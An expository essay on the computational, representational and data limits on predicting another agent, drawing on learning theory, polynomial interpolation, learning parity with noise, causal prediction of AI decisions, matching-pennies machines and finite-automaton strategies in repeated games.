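# Computational and representational limits on predicting another agent's behaviour

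## What predicting another agent requires

Predicting another agent means forecasting what it will do, such as which card a player will lay, which route a driver will take or what a program will print. Game theory, computability theory, learning theory and decision theory all contain results on when such forecasts are possible, and many of these results are negative. The predictor is the agent that makes the forecast, and the target is the agent whose behaviour it forecasts. Either may be a person, an animal or a program.

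In *prediction and capacity to represent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sebastian Benthall (sbenthall, 2014) gave two conditions for an agent to be predictable. The agent must be observable, so that the predictor can collect data on it, and it must have an internal structure that the predictor can represent. Commenters objected to the second condition. One knew when birds migrate without knowing anything about their internal structure, and another made the same point about driving a car. A commenter called Dagon proposed dropping the distinction between insides and outsides and asking how large a model must be to predict correctly. A highly redundant target may have a perfect model much smaller than itself, but other targets may have no perfect model smaller than themselves. Benthall agreed, and in a follow-up post, *more on predicting agents*, he restated the requirements as observations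 of the target and the capacity to model it accurately enough. He added that computational speed, meaning which functions the predictor can compute in a given span of real time, could matter too.

### Data, model class and computation

Benthall's requirements and his remark about speed come to three resources: data on the target, a model class (the set of hypotheses about the target that the predictor is able to represent), and computation. Learning theory has a standard way of accounting for them. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, take the amount by which a learning program does worse than the best possible predictor and split it into a sum:

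E = E(approximation) + E(estimation) + E(optimization)

The approximation error is the gap between the best hypothesis in the model class and the best hypothesis of any kind. The estimation error arises because the program picks the hypothesis that best fits a finite sample, which may not be the one that best fits the target. The optimization error arises because the program stops searching before it finds the best fit to the sample.

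A larger model class lowers the approximation error, but with the same sample it raises the estimation error and takes longer to search. Including every possible hypothesis therefore does not guarantee better predictions. More data lowers the estimation error but takes longer to process. Bottou and Bousquet find that when time is the main limit, a rough search over many examples can predict better than an exact search over few.

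In these terms, a predictor faces a representational limit when nothing in its model class matches the target well enough, so the approximation error stays too large however much data and time it has. It faces a computational limit when it cannot find or run a matching hypothesis in the time available. The optimization error covers only the failure to find one, but a predictor may also have a matching hypothesis and be unable to run it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point this out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that face an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent might know the true physics of its world and the exact starting conditions, and still be able to work out the consequences only very approximately.

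One reader of Benthall's second post objected that for many nonlinear systems, no sufficiently accurate model exists past a certain threshold. The objection is fair, but a predictor of such a system usually lacks precise enough data. Even if it has the right equations and a fast computer, small errors in measuring the starting state grow until the forecast is useless.

### What counts as a successful forecast

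"Sufficient accuracy" needs a standard, and matching pennies is the simplest game for comparing standards. Two players each lay down a coin. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ.

The most demanding standard is to name the target's exact next action every time. This suits a target that follows a fixed rule, but makes little sense for one that plays a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. For example, if the target in matching pennies shows heads with probability 1/3, independently in each round, no predictor can reliably call every round. The best possible forecast is a 1/3 chance of heads in each round.

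A predictor of such a target can still get the probabilities right or wrong, and the usual measure of how wrong is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write p for the true probability of heads and q for the forecast. In bits, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

*Entropy and Geometry of Quantum States* (2016) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 1/3 of the time but that an observer wrongly believes is fair.

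The divergence is ⅓ log₂(⅔) + ⅔ log₂(4/3), or about −0.195 + 0.277 = 0.082 bits per toss. This accumulates, so after 100 tosses the fair-coin model typically assigns the observed sequence about 1/290 of the probability that the true model assigns it.

Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, lists the main properties of the divergence. It is zero when the two distributions match exactly. It is not symmetric. Mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads a third of the time gives 0.085 bits, while the reverse mistake gives 0.082. It is infinite when the forecast gives probability zero to something the target sometimes does.

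For many purposes, a predictor only needs a forecast good enough to find its best response, the game-theory term for the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player. If a target shows heads 1/3 of the time, a predictor that wins by matching it should show tails in every round, which wins two rounds in three. A predictor that puts heads at 51% is off by only 0.09 bits, yet it shows heads and wins one round in three. A predictor that puts heads at 1% is off by 1.31 bits, but it shows tails and does as well as possible. Against a target that plays heads and tails at even odds, a predictor gains nothing from knowing the exact probabilities. Benthall allowed for judging forecasts by their accuracy or their usefulness, suggesting a threshold on Kullback-Leibler divergence or a measure that depends on the utilities at stake.

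### Behaviour and source code

Some predictors see only what the target does, while others have its source code, the program that produces its actions. In the comments on Benthall's first post, Ilya Shpitser wrote that prediction just needs a good statistical model of the observations. Richard Kennaway replied that this holds only for a predictor that never interacts with the target, because interacting is an intervention, and predicting the effect of an intervention requires a causal model.

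Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give results that mostly favour Kennaway. Their observer knows exactly how every decision turns out in one environment and what the target is trying to maximize. It may also assume that the target does maximize it and has correct beliefs about what its decisions do in that environment. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system then moves to patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two internal models fit everything the observer has seen but lead to different choices in the new setting. Under one, treatment B has an average payoff of 0.8 and A has 0.2, so the system picks B. Under the other, A has 0.8 and B has 0.4, so it picks A.

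This observer lacks data from the new setting. A faster computer would not help, and neither would a larger model class, because the observer can already represent both models. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can often still rule out some decisions. They call a target weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if it can rule out all but one. Ruling out decisions tends to be easier when the new condition was already common in the old data. If the target learns only that some mechanism has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decisions.

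A predictor with the target's source code avoids this problem. It can run the code on the new input, with the same random bits if the target uses any, and read off the action. It still needs enough computation to run the code, and two older bodies of theory describe the limits on that computation.

Computability theory studies what a program can work out given unlimited time. Its standard model is the Turing machine, an idealized computer with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of a machine that alternates between two states, writing 0 in one and 1 in the other and moving right each time, so that it prints 010101 without end. A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it.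 No Turing machine can correctly determine for every program whether that program will ever halt, so even a predictor with the target's source code has no general method for finding out whether the target will ever act.

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the length n of the input. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses the example of sorting a list, which simple methods do in about n² steps. In exponential time, the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, as when a program tries every on-off setting of n switches. At a billion steps a second and n = 100, sorting the list takes a hundred-thousandth of a second, while trying every switch setting takes about 40 trillion years.

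Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the second question is more than an engineering matter. He counts economic rationality and the problem of logical omniscience (the assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs) among the topics that complexity theory changes. The case seems strong for prediction, because a forecast must arrive before the target acts, and some delays come from the problem itself and would remain on any hardware.

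The word "polynomial" has two unrelated uses in this subject. A polynomial rule of degree k computes the target's action as a polynomial of degree k in the input, such as 3x² + 1 for k = 2. The term describes the rule's form, while "polynomial time" describes how long a computation runs. The rule "heads in even rounds, tails in odd ones" is not a polynomial in the round number, but a program can evaluate it almost instantly. A polynomial with a trillion coefficients is still a polynomial rule, but it is slow to evaluate.

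### Predictors inside the world

In textbook models, the agent stands outside the world it reasons about and can be as large as it needs to be. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold in his head the whole game and every other game he might be playing. Their second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to understand. She is smaller than the environment, so she cannot store an exact model of it. A complete model would also have to include Emmy, and that part alone would be as big as she is.

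This is a representational limit, and it undermines the usual guarantees for learning by Bayes' rule, in which the predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. Most of those guarantees assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. One guarantee holds without this assumption. If the predictor initially gives a hypothesis a probability of 1/1024, its forecasts will fall at most 10 bits behind that hypothesis in total, however long the run. But even the best hypothesis may predict poorly, and the predictor's beliefs may swing among the hypotheses forever.

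Emmy's difficulty is in modelling the whole world, and a single target is only part of that world. A large predictor may be able to hold a complete model of a simple target and still have capacity left. Size is a harder constraint when the target is also modelling the predictor, because two agents cannot each contain a full copy of the other plus anything else.

The most important distinction among targets is whether they respond to being predicted. Some follow a fixed rule that makes no reference to how the predictor forecasts. These targets may react to the predictor's past moves, but a correct hypothesis about them stays correct whatever the predictor comes to believe. Other targets do respond to being predicted. Demski and Garrabrant compare this situation to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong. Every map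 will be false, however much data, paper and time the mapmaker has. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure if both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance. Access to each other's source code does not solve the problem, because if each player tries to find out what the other will do by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes.

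## An agent that acts by a polynomial rule

In *more on predicting agents*, Benthall used a small game to illustrate the capacity to model a target. The target receives a number x and responds with f(x), where f is a polynomial of degree k. The predictor watches inputs and responses, and it can represent polynomials of degree up to j. Benthall wrote that the predictor can in principle forecast perfectly if j > k, and that it will usually get some cases wrong if j < k. He did not mention j = k, where perfect prediction is also possible, so the correct condition is j ≥ k. This condition is both necessary and sufficient because a polynomial of degree k has at most k roots (inputs where it equals zero), unless it is zero everywhere.

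### How many observations fix the rule

Suppose the predictor has seen the target's exact response at k + 1 different inputs, and two polynomials of degree at most k both fit those responses. Their difference also has degree at most k, and it equals zero at all k + 1 inputs. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most k has at most k roots, so the difference must be zero and the two polynomials are the same.

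Take the cubic f(x) = x³ − 2x + 1, which gives 1, 0, 5 and 22 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Those four values determine the whole rule. Lagrange's interpolation formula turns them into a forecast for any other input, as a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the inputs. For x = 10 the weights are −84, 280, −315 and 120, and the forecast is

−84·1 + 280·0 − 315·5 + 120·22 = 981,

which is exactly f(10). With weights this large, the observations have to be accurate. If each of the four could be off by 0.01, the forecast at x = 10 could be off by almost 8.

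The predictor can manage without knowing k in advance by always forecasting with the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data so far. Once it has seen k + 1 different inputs, that polynomial is f, and every later forecast is right. But a predictor with no upper bound on the degree can never tell that it has reached this point. After m observations at x₁, …, xₘ, adding any nonzero constant multiple of (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₘ) to f gives another polynomial that fits all the data and disagrees with f at every other input.

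Now suppose j < k, and let g be any polynomial the predictor can represent. Then f − g has degree k, so it has at most k roots, and g agrees with f at no more than k inputs. In the example, the quadratic that matches f at x = 0, 1 and 2 is 3x² − 4x + 1. It falls short of f by x(x − 1)(x − 2), which is 6 at x = 3 and 720 at x = 10. More data would not help, because no quadratic matches this cubic at more than three inputs.

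### How close a simpler rule can come

A forecast that is never exactly right may still be close. Pafnuty Chebyshev worked out how well lower-degree polynomials can approximate higher-degree ones on an interval. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best quadratic approximation to the example is the straight line 1 − 1.25x, which is never off by more than 1/4.

No quadratic has a smaller maximum error than the line. The line's error is x³ − 0.75x, which equals −1/4, 1/4, −1/4 and 1/4 at x = −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1. If a quadratic had a maximum error below 1/4, the difference between it and the line would change sign between each of those four points and the next. The difference would then have at least three roots, but a quadratic can have at most two.

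The predictor's error also depends on where it observes the target. The quadratic fitted at x = 0, 1 and 2 is off by 6 at x = −1. If the predictor had instead observed the target at x = 0 and x = ±0.866, fitting a quadratic would have given exactly the best line.

The size of the error depends on the range. On the interval from −L to L, the best quadratic for this cubic has an error of L³/4, which is 0.00025 for L = 0.1 and 250 for L = 10. More generally, if f has degree k and leading coefficient 1, the best polynomial of lower degree has an error of 2(L/2)ᵏ. For k = 10, that is about 0.002 when L = 1 and about 19.5 million when L = 10. Raising the target's degree therefore increases the error on a wide range and reduces it on a narrow one.

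Whether an error of 1/4 matters depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose the target is a driver who turns left when f(x) is positive and right when it is negative. Between −1 and 1, the cubic changes sign at about 0.618 and the line 1 − 1.25x changes sign at 0.8, so a predictor using the line gets the turn wrong on about 9% of the interval. A predictor with j = 1 could instead get every turn right on this interval by using a line that crosses zero where the cubic does, although that line is further from f on average.

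### Arithmetic with no near misses

Chebyshev's approximation has no counterpart in arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. Computers often use this arithmetic. The numbers 0 to p − 1 form a finite field, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The argument about roots still holds, so k + 1 observations fix a rule of degree k. But errors have no useful ranking by size, because multiplying an error of 1 by the right number turns it into any other error. A wrong hypothesis of lower degree matches the target at no more than k of the p inputs, so with k = 3 and a prime near 65,000, it is right at no more than three of about 65,000 inputs.

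Partial data is also much less useful in modular arithmetic. Suppose a predictor knows the target is a polynomial of degree at most 3 and has seen the example's values at x = 0, 1 and 2. Every candidate has the form 3x² − 4x + 1 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), so its value at x = 3 is 16 + 6c. In ordinary arithmetic, a predictor that also knows c lies between −2 and 2 can place the answer between 4 and 28. Modulo 7, the seven possible values of c give 2, 1, 0, 6, 5, 4 and 3, so each possible answer occurs exactly once. If the target's coefficients were random, the three observations therefore reveal nothing about the value at x = 3, but a fourth observation would determine the whole polynomial.

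*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) builds a cryptographic scheme on this property. To share a secret number, one picks a polynomial of degree k whose value at zero is the secret and whose other coefficients are random modulo p. Each participant receives the polynomial's value at a different nonzero input. Any k + 1 participants can interpolate to recover the secret, but k of them together know no more about it than an outsider. Shamir opens with an older puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. The smallest solution with mechanical locks requires 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, whereas a polynomial of degree 5 requires each scientist to carry only one number.

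The k participants in Shamir's scheme can represent the right polynomial, but no amount of computing would let them identify it, because p different polynomials fit their data equally well. They therefore face neither a representational limit nor a computational one.

### What a larger model class costs

Computation is rarely the obstacle when the rule has a single input. Shamir notes that the number of steps in simple interpolation methods grows with the square of the number of points, while better methods need only about n log² n steps for n points. Even the simple methods need only about a million steps for a rule of degree 1,000.

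Real targets usually respond to many inputs at once. A polynomial of degree k in n inputs has C(n + k, k) coefficients, one for each product of at most k inputs, with repeats allowed. Each observation gives one linear equation in the coefficients, so the predictor needs at least as many observations as coefficients. Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving N linear equations in N unknowns, takes about N³/3 steps and stores N² numbers. For 100 inputs, at a billion steps a second and eight bytes a number, the requirements are as follows.

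| Degree | Coefficients | Time to solve | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.3 milliseconds | 82 kilobytes |
| 2 | 5,151 | 46 seconds | 212 megabytes |
| 3 | 176,851 | 21 days | 250 gigabytes |
| 4 | 4,598,126 | about 1,000 years | 169 terabytes |
| 5 | 96,560,646 | about 9.5 million years | 75 petabytes |

A machine a billion times faster would solve the degree-5 case in three and a half days, so faster hardware can greatly relax this limit, but it cannot speed up data collection. At one observation a second, a predictor would need two days to collect enough data for degree 3 and three years for degree 5.

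For any fixed degree, these requirements grow only as a power of n, but they grow exponentially if the degree rises along with the number of inputs. A predictor that allows for degree 100 in 100 inputs has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients to find. A larger j makes Benthall's condition j ≥ k easier to meet, but a predictor that has to be certain needs one observation for every coefficient it allows for. If the target's rule is linear in 100 inputs, a predictor that knows this needs 101 well-placed observations, while one that allows for cubics needs 176,851 to rule them all out.

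### Parity and the choice of representation

The degree of a rule also depends on the arithmetic the predictor writes it in. Suppose the target looks at n yes-or-no features of its situation, coded as 1 and 0, and acts if an odd number of the features on a secret list are present. This is a parity rule. In two-element arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, the rule is the sum of the listed features, so its degree is one.

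With ordinary numbers, the parity of two features is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and the parity of three needs a term in x₁x₂x₃. If the list contains all n features, the polynomial has degree n and 2ⁿ coefficients, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. If all inputs are equally likely, the lower-degree polynomial with the smallest average squared error is the constant 1/2. For n = 100, a predictor with j = 99 in ordinary arithmetic therefore does no better than chance, while a predictor with j = 1 in two-element arithmetic can represent the same target exactly.

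Learning a parity rule from exact data is easy in the right representation. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman explain the standard method in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. If one input is the sum of some earlier inputs, its response is the sum of their responses. Suppose a target with three features responds 1 to 110, 1 to 011 and 0 to 111. Adding the first and third inputs gives 001, and adding their responses gives 1, so the rule uses the third feature. Adding the second and third gives 100 and response 1, so it also uses the first feature. Adding 110 and 100 gives 010 and response 0, so it does not use the second. With 100 features, slightly more than 100 random observations are nearly always enough, and elimination takes less than a millisecond.

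Elimination becomes unreliable when the target's responses are noisy. Suppose the target randomly does the opposite of what its rule prescribes a quarter of the time. Adding responses together also adds up their errors, and Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s responses is then wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1). This is 37.5% for two responses and 49.95% for ten. Elimination with 100 features typically adds about 50 responses, so the result is practically a coin toss.

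The predictor still has enough information. A number of observations proportional to n is enough to single out the true rule, because with high probability it fits the data better than any of the others. The difficulty is finding it among 2ⁿ candidates. Blum and colleagues found a faster method, which uses far more data so that it can add fewer responses. With 100 features, one version splits each input into four blocks of 25 and starts from about 134 million observations:

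1. Sort the inputs by their last block.
2. Within each group, add one input to all the others. This turns their last block into zeros.
3. Do the same for the third block and then for the second.

About 33 million inputs remain, all zeros outside the first block, and each is the sum of only eight originals. There is a good chance that one of them is 1 followed by 99 zeros. The correct response to that input shows whether the first feature is on the list, and the sum of the eight original responses matches it 50.2% of the time. Repeating the procedure about a million times with fresh data makes the answer reliable. The total is something like a hundred trillion observations, which is enormous but far below 10³⁰.

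This method's running time grows roughly as 2 to the power n/log n. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists no fundamentally faster method for learning parity with noise (LPN) at a fixed noise rate. Cryptographers have built encryption systems that rely on the problem being hard. Nobody has proved that it is, and the partial evidence consists of reductions, which show that anyone who could solve random cases quickly could also solve the worst cases of some other problem quickly.

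Earlier reductions applied only when the noise rate was close to 1/2. Aggarwal and colleagues extend them to rates such as 1/√n (10% for 100 features), which one important type of encryption needs. To do this, they assume that two particular problems about error-correcting codes are both hard for the same code. They call this assumption non-standard and know of no one who has studied it separately. The main evidence for a computational limit here is that decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed.

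Some limits on predictors with little memory have been proved without relying on unproven assumptions, and they hold even without noise. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that a predictor that sees random inputs one at a time and has less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of observations exponential in n to learn a parity rule on n features. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (Beame, Oveis Gharan and Yang, 2017) extends this to quadratic and other low-degree rules in two-element arithmetic. A quadratic rule in 100 features, with no constant term, has 5,050 coefficients. A predictor can store about that many observations of 101 bits each, roughly 64 kilobytes, and solve the equations. Alternatively, it can keep only a few thousand bits and wait for inputs with just one or two features present, each of which turns up about once in 10³⁰ observations.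 Beame and colleagues prove that no method does fundamentally better than these two.

In *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning*, Garg, Raz and Tal (2017) independently prove a similar result for almost every degree. Their bound concerns only the predictor's memory and number of observations, and allows it unlimited computing power. The same bound holds even if the predictor only has to do slightly better than guessing.

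These obstacles apply to a predictor that only watches. A predictor that can choose the target's inputs can learn a parity rule by presenting each feature on its own, which takes 100 trials for 100 features and very little memory. If the target errs a quarter of the time, independently on each trial, the predictor can repeat each trial a hundred times and take the majority response.

### Behaviour outside the observed range

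In the polynomial game, four observations between 0 and 3 determine what a cubic target will do at x = 10 or x = 1,000. The assumption about degree makes this possible. If the target might follow one polynomial below x = 3 and another above it, no amount of data from below 3 would help predict what it does at x = 10. In work presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bellot, Richens and Everitt study targets for which only a weaker assumption links one situation to another.

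The link is the target's causal model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors. Bellot and colleagues assume that the target maximizes its expected payoff under this model. They also assume that the model is grounded, which means it gives the correct effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the target.

In the medical example, where a second drug fixes the new patients' blood pressure, the observer looks for the smallest advantage that treatment B could have over A under any model consistent with the data. If treatments either work (payoff 1) or fail (payoff 0), this is

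P(fixed value and success, under B) + P(fixed value and failure, under A) − 1.

If B's smallest possible advantage is positive, the target must prefer B. In the example, 40% of the original patients already had the fixed value, and B worked for all of them while A worked for half. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so the target's model could predict any outcome for them. In the worst case for B, A works for all of them and B for none. B then succeeds for 40% of patients and A for 20% + 60% = 80%, so B's smallest possible advantage is −0.4. The same calculation for A gives −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

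If 90% of the original patients had already had the fixed value, with the same success rates among them, B would succeed for at least 90% and A for at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the target would have to choose B. The same holds whenever the share with the fixed value is above two-thirds. Below that, neither data on more patients of the same kind nor a faster computer would help.

Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. If the target's beliefs about the original environment may be somewhat wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of the distance between two distributions), the two figures drop to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the target has its own goal, which it counts as met in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, they become −0.64 and −0.82. To narrow the bounds, the observer needs to watch the target in further environments or know something about the structure of its causal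 model, which would play the role that the degree plays in the polynomial game.

### Prediction as a measure of intelligence

Benthall used the polynomial game to argue that one way to think about the relative intelligence of two agents is to ask whether one can predict the other. An agent that can predict its opponent, while the opponent cannot predict it, may have a decisive strategic advantage. He liked that this measure does not depend on what either agent wants.

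The game shows a problem with the measure. Each agent has both a degree for the rule it acts by and a highest degree it can represent, and the two are separate. Three example agents illustrate the problem.

| Agent | Acts by a rule of degree | Can represent up to degree |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 5 | 0 |

X can predict Y, and Y can predict Z, but neither prediction works in reverse. Yet X cannot predict Z, so the measure does not put the three in order. X also ranks above Y because it acts by a more complicated rule, although Y is a far better modeller.

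One commenter argued that, by Benthall's definition, an agent can make it harder for others to be smarter than it by acting more randomly, even if this gets it less of what it wants. Nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator, which is not intelligent. The generator would not be smarter than anyone either, because it cannot predict anyone, but a definition that ranks nothing above it is still a poor measure of intelligence.

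Benthall could answer that the objection assumes the wrong standard. He suggested judging forecasts by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a forecast of even odds has zero divergence from a fair coin. By that standard, anyone who can represent the number 1/2 predicts the coin perfectly. The coin then ranks at the bottom, as it should, but the ranking is no longer linked to strategic advantage, because a player with this perfect forecast still wins only half the rounds of matching pennies.

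Another objection is that someone can predict an opponent without choosing well themselves. A commenter argued that someone who can predict an agent may still be less intelligent than it, because they could copy its choices but might not realize they should. Suppose Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence, and both know this. Each can predict the other but thinks their own way is better. To find out who is right, someone has to test both strategies, which another commenter said would take many trials in varied circumstances. To copy Bob, Alice would also need to know what he would do in her position, where she may never have seen him, so the limits found by Bellot and colleagues apply.

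An observer may also be able to forecast the result of an agent's moves without being able to forecast the moves themselves. According to the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, someone who believes that Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, plays better than a certain Mr. G puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won, but need not know which moves will lead there. A player who moves at random is also hard to predict move by move, but differs from Kasparov in that they will almost certainly lose. Forecasting the winner requires knowing what the players are trying to achieve, which Benthall's measure leaves out.

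Benthall also argued that an agent would change its utility function (its ranking of outcomes) as it became more intelligent, partly to stay unpredictable to adversaries. A commenter replied that this is unnecessary. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with fixed goals does well to choose each option at random a third of the time, and a player without true randomness can compute pseudorandom choices instead. Changing its goals would only make it pursue something it does not now want. The reply seems right, since an agent can make its behaviour more complicated without changing what it wants.

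Benthall's later paper *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) ties intelligence to predicting the environment in general. It argues that an AI system could make itself superintelligent only if it could rapidly improve its predictions by modifying itself, and that there are important limits on this. By this measure, an agent gains nothing by being hard to predict, and a random number generator would rank last because it predicts nothing.

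## An opponent that is a finite automaton

People who try to play matching pennies at random usually fall into patterns. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a relay machine that looked for these patterns and used them to predict the player's next choice. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes both designs.

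Hagelbarger's machine kept track of whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play. This gives eight situations. For each one, a counter from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or changing would have won more often recently. If the machine had won its last two plays in the current situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of them, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had won neither, it chose at random.

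Shannon's machine used about half as many relays and tracked the same eight situations from the human player's side. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes his memo on it. In one situation, the player loses, changes their choice and then wins. If the player had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine bet on that reaction again. Otherwise it chose at random. It therefore needed only two bits per situation, or 16 bits in total, which matches the memory size given in a South China Morning Post book review.

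Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%, according to *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). That is 320 more wins than an even split, and luck alone would rarely give a surplus above 100. The newspaper review says Shannon's machine beat "all comers" but gives no count. When the two inventors connected their machines for several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both as programs, and Shannon's won by 55.8 to 44.2 in games of 100 plays. Their own program, which searches the whole history for repeated patterns, beat Shannon's by 57.3 to 42.7. Tian and colleagues wrote a program that estimates how many steps ahead the player is reasoning, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

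The machines beat people because people's choices, unlike coin tosses, depended in a regular way on the last few plays, and a machine needs only a small memory to detect that kind of regularity.

### Strategies with a fixed number of states

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states. Used as a strategy in a repeated game, it has an action for each state and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the other player's action. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The standard example of an automaton strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which has two states and cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move.

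| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Game theorists measure the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. This number grows quickly with memory, because b bits can be set in 2^b ways. Shannon's 16 bits alone have 65,536 settings.

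The number of states corresponds to the degree in Benthall's polynomial game, where a predictor needed only to match the target's degree. Matching an automaton's number of states is enough if the predictor already knows which automaton it faces, because in matching pennies it can run a copy and show the same coin. Makarov's *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) gives a standard argument that n² states are enough if the predictor knows everything about an n-state target except its starting state. A predictor that knows only the target's number of states needs far more states.

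### How much larger the predictor must be

Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) deals with zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of such a game is the average payoff each side can guarantee with the right mixed strategy, which in matching pennies means winning half the time. In Ben-Porath's model, each player chooses an automaton, possibly at random, and the two automata play the game forever. He proved that as both automata grow, the value of this repeated game approaches the value of a single round, even if one player's automaton is polynomially larger than the other's. As Makarov states the theorem, the same holds for any size advantage that is less than exponential.

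The reason is that the smaller player can protect itself with a long random pattern. Suppose the target in matching pennies has n states. Before the game it tosses a fair coin n times, then it repeats the resulting sequence throughout the game, ignoring the predictor. Any predictor with m states, chosen without knowledge of the tosses, begins each pass through the sequence in one of those m states. From any particular starting state, its moves during a pass are n guesses at fair coin tosses, so it wins half of them on average. The probability that it wins more than a fraction 1/2 + ε of them is at most e^(−2ε²n).

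With m possible starting states, the sequence may happen to suit one of them. The probability that at least one starting state gives a win rate above 1/2 + ε is at most

m · e^(−2ε²n).

If no starting state gives the predictor a win rate above a given level over one pass through the target's cycle, the predictor cannot exceed that rate on any pass, however long the game lasts. For a target with 1,000 states and a predictor with a million, the probability that the predictor can sustain a win rate above 60% is at most 0.2%. With 2,000 target states, the same bound holds for a predictor with nearly 500 trillion states.

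After 1,000 rounds this predictor has seen the entire pattern, which then repeats. But its million states hold only about 20 bits of memory, so it can't store the pattern's 1,000 bits. This limit is representational and, like Raz's memory bounds for parity rules, would hold even with unlimited computing power.

A predictor needs about 2ⁿ states to win all but finitely many rounds against every n-state target. Makarov proves the lower bound by counting patterns. For n = 20, there are 52,377 repeating patterns of 20 coins, counting rotations as the same pattern and excluding those that just repeat a shorter one. To beat a target that plays one of these patterns, the predictor must eventually settle into a loop of states that reproduces it. Different patterns need separate loops of at least 20 states each, so the predictor needs at least 1,047,540 states.

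Ben-Porath builds a predictor that always succeeds by listing every n-state automaton, playing perfectly against the first, and moving to the next after a loss. Each loss refutes one hypothesis, so the predictor eventually reaches the right one. For n = 10, this takes about 10²⁵ states. Makarov reduces this to about 900 million by noticing that, to win every round, a predictor has to model only what the target does after losing. Many automata do the same thing after losing, so there are far fewer hypotheses to try. However, the predictor can no longer work out which state the target is in when it moves to a new hypothesis. Makarov therefore puts many copies of each hypothesis in random order and proves that at least one order beats every target, though he does not identify it.

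*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) shows that if n is large, a predictor with 1.999ⁿ states still wins nearly every round, so its win rate does not jump at 2ⁿ. The paper leaves open how the win rate rises from one half to nearly one as the exponent grows. Neyman conjectured in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that it jumps at most once during this rise.

### Limits that make cooperation possible

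In the prisoner's dilemma, a limit on the number of states can help both players. Suppose they play exactly ten rounds. Defecting in round ten is safe, because the other player has no later round in which to retaliate. If both will defect in round ten whatever happens, then defecting in round nine is safe too, and so on back to round one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In every equilibrium between players without limits, both defect in all ten rounds.

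Now suppose each player may use at most nine states. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each. With the payoffs above, the only way to do better against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 31. An automaton needs ten states to do this. If it were in the same state in two of the first nine rounds, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperation for the rest of the game and never defect. No nine-state player can therefore improve on tit-for-tat, so mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, presents the same case for an n-round game with between 2 and n − 1 states.

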